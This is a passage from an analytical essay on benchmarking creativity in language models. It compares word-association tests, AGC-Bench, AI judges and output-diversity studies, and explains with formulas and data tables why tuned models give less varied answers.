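where v is the test's raw correlation with the benchmark, a is the test's correlation with general capability, and R is the benchmark's correlation with general capability. For Arena, R is 0.87. The reported results imply that a is roughly 0.63 for the Remote Associates Test, so the adjusted correlation is (0.62 − 0.55) ÷ 0.49, or about 0.15. For the Divergent Association Task, a is only about 0.34. It starts with a lower raw correlation, 0.49, but loses much less of it.

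The Divergent Association Task is the only one of the four tests that still predicts all three writing benchmarks after adjusting for MMLU-Pro scores. This is fairly good evidence that it measures something relevant to writing that a knowledge test does not. However, MMLU-Pro is a single test, and adjusting for a broader measure of capability might weaken the correlation further.

The Conditional Divergent Association Task adds appropriateness, which brings it closer to the standard definition of creativity, but it predicts none of the seven benchmarks. One reason may be that it uses appropriateness only as a threshold. Once a model's words relate to the cue more closely than random nouns do, only the distance between the words affects the score. When Schapiro and colleagues scored appropriateness by itself, it correlated at 0.50 with Arena and 0.42 with EQ-Bench.

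None of the tests predicts output diversity, not even the one that asks for different words. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value between about −0.1 and 0.6, so there may still be a moderate relationship. But there is also reason to expect little relationship in models, because the Divergent Association Task measures differences within one list, and a model can give nearly the same excellent list every time. In Bellemare-Pepin's data, "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. A high score on what Schapiro and colleagues call *point creativity*, the ability to produce one original answer, is therefore no reason to expect *distributional creativity*, the ability to keep producing different ones.

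### Why a pure creativity score may be impossible

Schapiro and colleagues prove that, for a benchmark like Arena, no test can both predict creative writing perfectly and be unrelated to general capability.

A test that agreed perfectly with Arena would have a raw correlation v of 1 and the same correlation with general capability as Arena, 0.87. The formula above then reduces to √(1 − R²) = √(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.49. Even a perfect test of creative writing would therefore correlate at only about 0.49 with the capability-free part of creative writing.

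For imperfect tests the limit is looser. Three correlations have to be consistent with each other, so once v and R are fixed, a can only vary within a certain range. Putting the most favorable value of a into the formula gives the general bound:

adjusted correlation ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

A test with a raw correlation of 0.9 with Arena can have an adjusted correlation of at most 0.82, while a test with a raw correlation of 0.49 can have an adjusted correlation as high as 1. A test that reached 1 this way would measure only the part of creative writing that general capability doesn't predict, and it would account for just 24% of the differences in Arena scores. A test designer can aim for a complete measure of creative writing or for one that is independent of capability, but no test can be both.

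This follows from the definition of creativity as much as from the algebra. A creative story has to be good as well as new, and a model needs general competence to keep a plot consistent or write a convincing character. If we remove everything that competence predicts from a creativity score, we also remove much of what makes the story good. A weak model with strange ideas could then score higher than a strong model with slightly less strange ideas and far better stories. Where the quality of the work depends on competence, no score can measure creativity separately from competence.

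The bound depends on R, which varies with the task and the models in the sample, so it doesn't show that creativity and capability are the same thing. Mazur scores correlate with MMLU-Pro at only 0.47, so the ceiling for a perfect test there is 0.88. R would probably be lower among models of similar capability, and their differences in creativity would be easier to isolate.

### Memory, length and the choice of embeddings

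A model's training data may include the test. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues warn that chatbots' answers to the Alternate Uses Task could come from test materials online. The Remote Associates Test is more vulnerable to this problem because each question has a fixed answer. Schapiro and colleagues took their 30 questions from a set that psychologists published in 2003. Several models got 28 or 29 of them right, but we can't tell how many of those answers they worked out rather than recalled.

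Models also seem to have learned how the Divergent Association Task is scored. Nakajima and colleagues asked them to maximize their score on the test, naming it but not explaining that the words should be different. Most model families scored higher than they had with the normal instructions. This suggests that their training data included descriptions of the test, though it doesn't prove that they had memorized particular lists.

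The choice of embeddings also affects the results. The standard set, GloVe, tends to exaggerate the distance between rare words, so a model can gain points by using obscure words. Nakajima and colleagues switched to a newer set, SBERT, which is less sensitive to this, and the rankings from the two sets correlated at 0.73. In the study of 55 models, the main results average three sets of embeddings. With GloVe alone, the Divergent Association Task's adjusted correlations with Arena and EQ-Bench fall to 0.29 and 0.31, and neither is statistically significant. Averaging is a sensible way to reduce noise, but the test in its standard form is likely to be a weaker measure than the main results suggest.

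The length of responses complicates scoring on the Alternate Uses Task. Domanti and colleagues collected 4,813 ideas for using a shoe or a fork, from 81 students and 81 separate conversations with ChatGPT-4o. Two trained people rated the ideas, as did ChatGPT-4o and two specialized AI scorers, OCSAI and CLAUS. Because ChatGPT-4o tends to embellish its ideas, the researchers had the AI systems rate every idea again after reducing it to its core, such as "portable Zen garden" without the instructions for filling the shoe with sand.

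| Rater | ChatGPT-4o, full answer | ChatGPT-4o, core idea | More creative students, full answer | More creative students, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.99 | – | 2.11 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.06 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.77 | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.02 | 3.09 | 3.10 |

All three AI raters scored ChatGPT-4o's full answers above those of the more creative half of the students, whereas the human raters scored the students' answers higher. With the extra detail removed, the AI raters also scored the students higher, although for OCSAI the difference was too small to be sure of. Much of ChatGPT-4o's advantage with the AI raters therefore seems to come from elaboration. We can't tell whether people have a milder form of the same bias, because the human raters never scored the core ideas alone. Some of the removed detail may also have contributed to the ideas'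 originality.

### AI judges of creative writing

Stories are too long for a simple distance score and too numerous for human raters, so many benchmarks use AI judges. Beaty and colleagues trained a judge of their own, AGC-Judge, on 48,299 ratings derived from three other AI models. They tested it on 718 short stories from an earlier study, for which they also had ratings from people and from a GPT model. The average creativity ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

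| Author | Stories | Human raters | GPT judge | AGC-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3 | 298 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4 | 120 | 2.94 | 3.92 | 2.98 |

The human raters scored GPT-4's stories about as creative as people's, with a difference of 0.01. The GPT judge put GPT-4 ahead by 0.83, and AGC-Judge put it ahead by 0.51. Yet both judges' rankings of individual stories agreed reasonably well with the human raters' (correlations of 0.66 and 0.65). A judge can therefore agree with human raters overall and still strongly favor one kind of author.

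Polish may not explain the preference. In another experiment, Beaty and colleagues had an AI model rewrite 25 human answers in a polished style and 25 AI answers in a casual one, while keeping every idea. AGC-Judge's scores barely changed. This fits the findings on shoes and forks, because a rewrite that keeps every idea also keeps the extra detail. Telling the judge about its likely bias and who had written each answer reduced the gap between models and people on the five shared tasks from 11.4 to 7.4 points, on a scale from 10 to 50. The correct gap is unknown because no human raters scored those answers.

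The comparison between the two models is more relevant to separability than the comparison between models and people. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3, but the human raters scored its stories only 0.09 points higher, while the GPT judge scored them 0.97 points higher. If AI judges generally prefer the writing of stronger models by this much, benchmarks that use them will make creativity look more closely tied to general capability than human ratings would. Two old models and one kind of very short story aren't enough to establish such a general preference, and the human raters may have overlooked real improvements.

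The same bias could affect the evidence for the Divergent Association Task. Its adjusted correlations were 0.53 and 0.68 with the two writing benchmarks that use AI judges, but 0.39 with Arena, where people vote. The test may partly predict AI judges' preferences.

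## How closely creativity scores follow general scores across models

An average over dozens of creativity tests and models is less likely to mislead than any single test. The comparison also needs a better measure of general capability than MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge.

### Fitting a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) devised in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A plain average of benchmark scores would be unfair because few models have taken the same tests. Each benchmark is also informative only for a while, because models get almost nothing right when it is too hard for them and almost everything right when it is too easy.

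The method assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 when a model's capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D, so the model should score 50% on that benchmark. The slope α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. The slope is low for benchmarks that mix very easy and very hard questions.

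On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23%, 33% and 88%. If the difficulty were 0, all three would score above 99%, so the benchmark would be useless for comparing them.

A computer program estimates C, D and α by starting with rough values and adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through a third model tested on both sets, so the gaps are tolerable. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fixed the difficulty of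 one benchmark at zero.

Ho and colleagues use a single number for each model to predict its benchmark scores. On average, their predictions account for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do, and the remaining variation is partly due to specialization. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. These figures are a useful baseline for creativity, because even ordinary benchmarks have about a fifth or more of their variation left unexplained.

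### One dominant factor

The index works because benchmarks rank models in similar ways. Epoch AI compared benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (A rank correlation uses only the order of the models.) The median was only somewhat higher for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for two in different categories (0.68).

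Factor analyses suggest the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that the first dimension explained 79% among 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. Krakauer's 90% came from far fewer models and only five benchmarks.

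The share of variation that the first dimension explains depends on which tests researchers include. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks with many missing scores, and the first dimension explained only about half of the variation. A second dimension barely exceeded what random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to carry out long tasks, but relatively weak at interpreting images and at very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Models have changed a great deal since then, so this profile may well be out of date.

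Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant factor. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are independent, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Both would produce much the same correlations. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had put a lot of effort into coding and its models' other skills did not all keep up.

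If the deep explanation is right, models should become more creative as a by-product of becoming more capable. If the contingent explanation is right, they will become more creative only as long as developers train them on something that rewards creativity, and today's correlation could disappear when their priorities change.

### Old and new models in one sample

Correlations across models are also higher when a sample mixes old and new models. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for tests to rank them differently.

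This effect alone can create a strong correlation. Suppose that last year's models average 40 on both a creativity test and a general test, and this year's average 70 on both. Within each year, the two scores are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10. In a sample with equal numbers of models from each year, the correlation between the scores is 0.69.

Zhu tried to measure how much of the general factor comes from differences in models' release dates. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the factor. Zhu then predicted every benchmark score from release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range for that drop is −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true effect could be large or nonexistent. When Zhu kept only one configuration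 of each model, the drop was 24 points.

The part of the correlation that comes from release dates reflects real improvement, since newer models are better at most things. That trend may be what matters for predicting what next year's models will do. But it is poor evidence that the same ability produces both scores, and it barely helps predict which of two models released this month is more creative.

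### What AGC-Bench found

To build AGC-Bench, Beaty and colleagues screened 3,101 papers, found 497 creativity benchmarks, and turned 78 of them into tests that run the same way on any model. Their published results use the 67 text datasets. In one, a model must straighten a jammed desk drawer with objects such as a bottle opener, a shoebox and a pair of pajamas. In others, it proposes further research after reading parts of a scientific paper, or writes the kind of amusing observation people have in the shower.

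The 83 models, all released between 2024 and 2026, answered up to 50 questions from each dataset, with their reasoning modes switched off by default. The researchers expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average model, then averaged these numbers across datasets. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Some models were specialists, such as Kimi K2.5, which came tenth overall but first in problem solving. But models that scored well in one of the six areas mostly scored well in the others. The creativity factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation, which implies an average correlation of about 0.78 between areas.

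The table compares the overall creativity score with several measures of general capability. All except the letter-string analogies come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

| General measure | Models | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math Index | 53 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Letter-string analogies (reasoning) | 82 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 57 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
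| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Intelligence Index (general) | 74 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Coding Index | 69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 35 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Where the paper's numbers are inconsistent, the figures here come from its appendix tables. For example, one passage gives the rank correlation with the Intelligence Index as 0.69, but the full table gives 0.77.

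The paper's main text bases its case for separability on the analogies and MMLU-Pro, which are among the weaker predictors of creativity. Beaty and colleagues prefer the analogies because they test reasoning with little help from knowledge, whereas the Intelligence Index mixes the two. That makes the analogies a good choice for testing whether creativity is the same as reasoning. The Intelligence Index is better suited to the broader question of whether creativity is separable from general capability, and it predicts creativity considerably better. Surprisingly, the best predictor of creativity with words was a test about images, although only 35 models had taken it.

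Larger models also tend to score higher on creativity. Among the 42 models whose developers disclose the number of parameters, the rank correlation between size and creativity was 0.69. Counting only the parameters a model uses for each word, a small fraction of the total in many recent designs, lowered the correlation to 0.37. The total may matter because it limits how much a model can know. But developers also tend to give their largest models the best data and the most training, so this correlation can't isolate the effect of size.

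### Is the creativity factor separate?

Part of the gap between 0.77 and a perfect correlation is measurement error, and the correction that psychologists use for human tests can remove it. The creativity score has a reliability of 0.96. If the Intelligence Index has one of 0.95, which is an assumption but a reasonable one for an average of many benchmarks, then

corrected correlation = 0.769 ÷ √(0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.805

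General capability would then account for about 65% of the differences in models' creativity rankings, up from 59% without the correction. With the ordinary correlation of 0.67, it would account for about half. Noise is unlikely to explain the rest, because the true correlation could be 1 only if the two reliabilities were about 0.77 each, far below what is normal for averages over this many questions.

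A third to a half of the variation in creativity scores therefore seems to be real but unpredictable from a general index. That is more than the model of Ho and colleagues leaves unexplained for an ordinary benchmark, although their comparison makes ordinary benchmarks look more predictable than they are, because the same scores go into the index. It is harder to tell whether the unexplained part is creativity.

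Beaty and colleagues tested this by controlling for reasoning ability. They predicted each model's score in each creative area from its score on the letter-string analogies, kept the residuals, and reran the factor analysis. One factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variation. They conclude that the creativity factor reflects more than reasoning ability.

The result is correct but unsurprising, because the analogies account for only about 30% of the differences in creativity scores. Removing them leaves in place whatever knowledge, coding skill and other general abilities contribute. A rough calculation shows what would happen with a stronger control. If two creative areas have a correlation r with each other, and each has a correlation a with the control, the correlation that remains between them is

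remaining correlation = (r − a²) ÷ (1 − a²)

The areas correlate at about 0.78 with each other and, on average, at about 0.48 with the analogies. The formula gives 0.71, close to the 0.72 that the published result implies. For the Intelligence Index, a is 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the type of correlation, which leaves a remaining correlation of 0.58 to 0.65. The creativity factor would therefore be smaller but would probably still exist. This is only an estimate, but it is better evidence for separability than the paper's test.

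What remains still might not be creativity, because of how AGC-Bench scores answers. Of its 78 datasets, 58 use a formula, such as whether the answer exactly matches the correct one or how many words it shares with a reference answer. These formulas suit puzzles with one solution, but on open-ended tasks a model may lose marks for writing a fresher metaphor than the one in the answer key. Most of the other datasets use AI judges, which may prefer the writing of stronger models. When the researchers analyzed the two groups separately, a dominant factor explained 73.6% of the variation in the formula-scored group and 85.5% in the judge-scored group. But the two factors may differ, and either could consist largely of general competence.

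The creativity factor explains 81.5% of the variation and the general factor 75–79%, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The general figures come from individual benchmarks, while the creativity figure comes from averages of about eleven datasets each, and averaging cancels out the peculiarities of individual tests. If every pair of the 67 datasets had a correlation of only 0.24, the averages for two areas would still have a correlation of about 0.78, but the first factor in an analysis of the individual datasets would explain only about 25% of the variation. The actual share is higher if datasets within an area resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Even so, the 81.5% is compatible with a lot of disagreement between individual creativity tests.

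A more convincing study would analyze creativity tests and general benchmarks together. Zhu did this for another supposedly distinct group, benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, and found that they did not form a factor of their own once the effect of release dates was removed. Zhu also tested whether several factors, estimated from the other benchmarks, could predict a model's score on the one left out better than a single index could. The factors did slightly better, accounting for 81% of the variation against 77%, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. Benchmarks outside the group showed a similar gain, so it was not evidence that professional work needs a special ability. Beaty and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could run both tests on creativity benchmarks.

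### The case for a distinct ability

The experiment with instructions looks like stronger evidence, because "be creative" had an effect of 1.40 and reasoning one of only 0.34. Beaty and colleagues take this as a sign that they are measuring creativity and not reasoning. The unit of these numbers matters, however:

effect = average change in score ÷ standard deviation of the change across models

The effect size is large when every model changes by a similar amount, even if that amount is small. Suppose an instruction raises scores by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Its effect size is about 1.4. If reasoning raises scores by 4 points on average but helps some models a lot and harms others, the standard deviation might be 12 points, and the effect size would be only 0.33 despite the larger average gain. The measure probably favors the instruction, because a simple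 instruction is likely to work in much the same way on every model, while reasoning modes differ between developers.

The scoring also favored the instruction to be creative. This experiment used the same five tasks as the comparison with people, and the scoring program rewarded novelty and diversity but not quality. An instruction to be creative asks for more or less what the program rewards. An instruction to be effective may discourage novelty and diversity, and there was no neutral instruction for comparison. Nearly all the answers (99.4%) were valid responses to the task, so the models weren't just producing nonsense, but a valid answer can still be a poor one. The two experiments also used different models. The results show that instructions can easily increase creative behavior, but not that this behavior comes from a distinct ability.

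Some models rank very differently when only novelty and diversity count. Ministral 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, ranked 69th of 80 on the full benchmark but third on the five tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.56. The published ranks are not entirely consistent (Kimi K2.5 is tenth in the main table and 18th in this comparison), but an eight-place error couldn't account for a move of 66 places.

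Noise could account for some of it. The five tasks have a reliability of only 0.64 for models, and the most extreme changes among 80 models are bound to include some lucky and unlucky results. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation from 0.56 to about 0.71, which still leaves about half of the differences unexplained. The small model's ideas may also have been more strange than good. However, the researchers also asked an AI judge to reward answers that were both novel and effective, and its scores correlated at 0.76 with the novelty-based ones. A high rank on the five tasks is therefore probably not just a measure of strangeness, although AI judges may overrate strange answers.

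Models that scored higher on AGC-Bench also agreed more closely with human raters when judging other people's creative work. A correlation of 0.34 remained after the researchers controlled for a reasoning test and a knowledge test. The benchmark therefore captures something relevant to creativity that those two tests miss. Some of it could still be general capability, because the researchers did not control for a general index.

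### Benchmarks that disagree

Smaller studies have reached different conclusions from AGC-Bench. CreativityPrism, a 2025 benchmark that Beaty and colleagues describe as the closest to theirs, tested 17 models on nine tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning. Scores correlated more strongly within these three areas than between them, and CreativityPrism infers that creative ability may not carry over from one area to another. Six of the nine tasks, or close versions of them, are also in AGC-Bench, so the difference can't be due to the tasks alone. CreativityPrism had too few models for a proper factor analysis and relied on one AI judge. But it also compared individual tasks, and averaging over many datasets would hide the kind of disagreement it found.

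Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim for separability in their LiveIdeaBench paper, *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*. They gave 41 models one scientific keyword at a time, from a set of 1,180 across 22 fields, and asked for research ideas. A changing panel of AI judges rated each idea for originality, feasibility and clarity, and a judge also assessed whether a model's ideas for the same keyword really differed. Scores on general benchmarks predicted the results poorly. QwQ-32B-preview, a fairly small model, did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode, despite much lower general scores.

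Schapiro and colleagues' data contain similar cases. Mistral Nemo got 45% on MMLU-Pro and 7.24 out of 10 on LiveIdeaBench, while Qwen2.5 72B got 72% and 6.62. Across all the models, the correlation between the two benchmarks was only 0.18. But nearly all the models scored between 6 and 7.5 on LiveIdeaBench, so small quirks in the judges' taste could change the ranking considerably. With about 22 models, a correlation of 0.18 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. In addition, the judges read only short proposals, and an idea that looks original and feasible on the page can still fail in the laboratory. Capable models may be better at avoiding such ideas.

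LiveIdeaBench is near the middle of a very wide range. Schapiro and colleagues correlated all seven of their creativity benchmarks with MMLU-Pro:

| Benchmark | What it scores | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Creative writing, by users' votes | 0.87 | 76% |
| EQ-Bench | Creative writing, by an AI judge | 0.77 | 59% |
| Kombine | Combinations of unrelated concepts | 0.61 | 37% |
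| Mazur | Short stories with required elements, by AI judges | 0.47 | 22% |
| LiveIdeaBench | Research ideas from one keyword | 0.18 | 3% |
| NoveltyBench | Different and good answers to the same request | −0.32 | 10% |
| Hivemind | Differences between repeated answers | −0.59 | 35% |

A reader would conclude from the first row alone that creativity is mostly general capability, and from the last row alone that capability makes models less creative. AGC-Bench's correlation of 0.62 with MMLU-Pro is an average over many kinds of task, so it depends on how many of each kind the researchers happened to include. Only one of the benchmark's six areas is brainstorming, while 20 of its datasets are on stories. A benchmark with more tests of output diversity would probably have found a weaker correlation.

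The rows are not strictly comparable because each benchmark covers a different set of models. The models on Arena include very weak ones, with MMLU-Pro scores as low as 22%, while most of the models with Mazur scores got above 60% on MMLU-Pro. That narrower range could account for much of the difference between 0.87 and 0.47, so the difference may have little to do with the two kinds of writing.

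Even in creative writing, where the correlation is strongest, some exceptions are consistent. Llama 4 Maverick got 81% on MMLU-Pro and Gemma 3 27B got 68%, but Gemma was ahead on all three writing benchmarks:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Arena | EQ-Bench | Mazur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 1307 | 944 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 1348 | 1256 | 7.99 |

Users, a single AI judge and a panel of AI judges all agreed on the order, which suggests that the difference that general scores leave unexplained is real rather than noise. It could be a difference in creativity, but also in style or in how closely a model follows a writing request.

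OpenAI's models also show that a more capable successor doesn't always score higher on creative writing. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the MMLU-Pro score rose from 75% to 87%, while the Arena writing score fell from 1423 to 1376 and the EQ-Bench score fell from 1484 to 1301. The Mazur score, however, rose from 8.18 to 8.60. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro rose by only one point, but EQ-Bench rose to 2019 and Arena recovered to 1429. MMLU-Pro scores had little room left to rise, so the one-point gain probably understates how much general capability improved. The divergence between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is harder to explain away, though a name like GPT-4o can cover several versions of a model, and the benchmarks may not have tested the same one.

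The negative correlations for output diversity, the most surprising results in the table, rest on only 20 to 30 models each. The true correlation is probably between −0.8 and −0.2 for Hivemind, and it could be zero for NoveltyBench. NoveltyBench scores also rise with quality, which tends to increase with capability and may offset some of the loss of variety. Mixing old and new models can exaggerate a negative correlation as easily as a positive one. If training methods have made newer models both more capable and more repetitive, capability and variety would be negatively correlated even if greater capability did not itself reduce variety.

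## Why more capable models often give less varied answers

Newer models are usually larger than older ones and have usually had more post-training, the stage in which a text predictor learns to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. If post-training makes answers less varied, developers could restore the variety and keep the capability, but they couldn't if the loss of variety comes with capability itself.

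### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a score z for every possible next word, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all possible words)

T is the temperature. The software then draws a word at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the text so far is "Time is a", and the only candidates are "river" with a score of 3, "thief" with 2 and "spoon" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. At a temperature of 2, they are 54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2%.

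A higher temperature therefore makes "thief" more likely, but it raises the probability of "spoon" more. If every word in a 20-word sentence carried the same risk of being nonsense, the chance of a sentence with no nonsense words would fall from 49% to 7%. Many systems limit this damage with *top-p sampling*, which draws only from the most probable words whose combined probability reaches a set level, such as 90%.

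### How reward training narrows the range

In reward-based post-training, each complete answer y gets a reward r(y), a number that usually comes from a program trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. Developers adjust the model to earn more reward, but they subtract a penalty if it drifts far from its starting point, because a model trained on reward alone can end up producing odd text that happens to score well. The quantity to maximize is

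average of r(y) − b × average of ln(p(y) ÷ p₀(y))

where p₀(y) is the probability of the answer before this training, p(y) is its probability afterwards, and b sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − b × ln(p(y) ÷ p₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, which gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ b)

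The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. The table applies the formula to three metaphors for time.

| Metaphor | Probability before | Reward | After, strong penalty (b = 1) | After, weak penalty (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 1.0 | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| Thief | 30% | 0.8 | 28.3% | 7.5% |
| Glacier | 20% | 0.5 | 14.0% | 0.2% |

The river metaphor gets only slightly more reward than the thief, but with a weak penalty it ends up with almost all of the probability. If all three got the same reward, their probabilities would not change. Reward training therefore narrows the range of answers only when their rewards differ. This narrowing is desirable if one answer is correct and the others are wrong. Real training stops short of the optimum and includes other stages, so the formula describes a tendency.

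### Raters who prefer familiar text

Rewards can differ even between equally good answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favor text to which an untuned model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings would not remove this *typicality bias*, because even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences would include it. Other biases reach models in the same way, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists raters' fondness for long answers and for flattery.

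The formula shows how much a typicality bias can matter. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus a × ln p₀(y), where a is the strength of the bias. Then

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(quality ÷ b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the exponent is 3. If the three metaphors are equally good, their probabilities change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 78%, 17% and 5%. The effect is much larger for rare answers. An equally good metaphor that the model originally gave once in 10,000 attempts would now appear about once in 160 billion.

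### The same models before and after tuning

The most direct evidence comes from models that developers have released both as *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, and as versions tuned to follow instructions. Schapiro and colleagues gave five such pairs the Divergent Association Task forty times each, so a model that never repeated a word would use 400 different words.

| Model | Score, base | Score, tuned | Distinct words, base | Distinct words, tuned | Most repeated word, tuned |
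|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 | basket (40 of 40 lists) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 | fjord (19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 | ocean (33) |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 | apple (40) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 | silence (35) |
| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 | |

Variety fell in all five pairs. The gain in score was less consistent, since Gemma accounts for more than 60% of it and Qwen's score fell. The prompts weren't quite identical, because the base models received the task as a text to complete, but that difference is unlikely to explain the drop from 341 words to 13.

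Raising the temperature barely increases variety. GPT-5.4 used 98 distinct words at a temperature of 1 and 99 at a temperature of 2, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in every list at both settings. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests why. When a prompt called for a choice between equally likely options, tuned models picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases that option's score was more than 14 points above the alternative's, giving it odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, but the odds are still about 1,100 to one.

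Tuned models can give varied answers. Command R+, a tuned model from Cohere, used 351 distinct words at a temperature of 1 and still ranked 14th of 55 on the test.

### How repetitive are today's models?

Word lists are an artificial task, so *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. The study sampled 50 answers to each request from every model and measured their similarity in meaning by the cosine between embeddings of whole answers. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. For example, two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

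Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests set too low a baseline for similarity. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and roughly a length, so they will look similar even if they express different ideas. They therefore measured pairs of answers that did express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the first comparison suggested.

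Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Judging whether 80% is unusually high would require human answers to the same request. The researchers collected some online in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of them.

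*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) includes a small human comparison. The researchers wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts, and these were more varied than most models' answers. For the models, they sampled ten answers per prompt and used a trained classifier to count how many were different, meaning that a user who had seen one would still benefit from seeing another. The classifier agreed with human judgments 79% of the time.

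They also calculated a *utility* score that combines variety with quality. It gives no credit for repeated answers and less credit for later ones, because users may stop reading. A model that gave the same answer ten times, with a quality of 9 out of 10, would score about 2, while one that gave ten different answers with a quality of 5 would score 5.

| Model | Utility | Different answers out of 10 |
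|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.11 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.27 | 2.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.50 | 1.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.36 | 1.76 |

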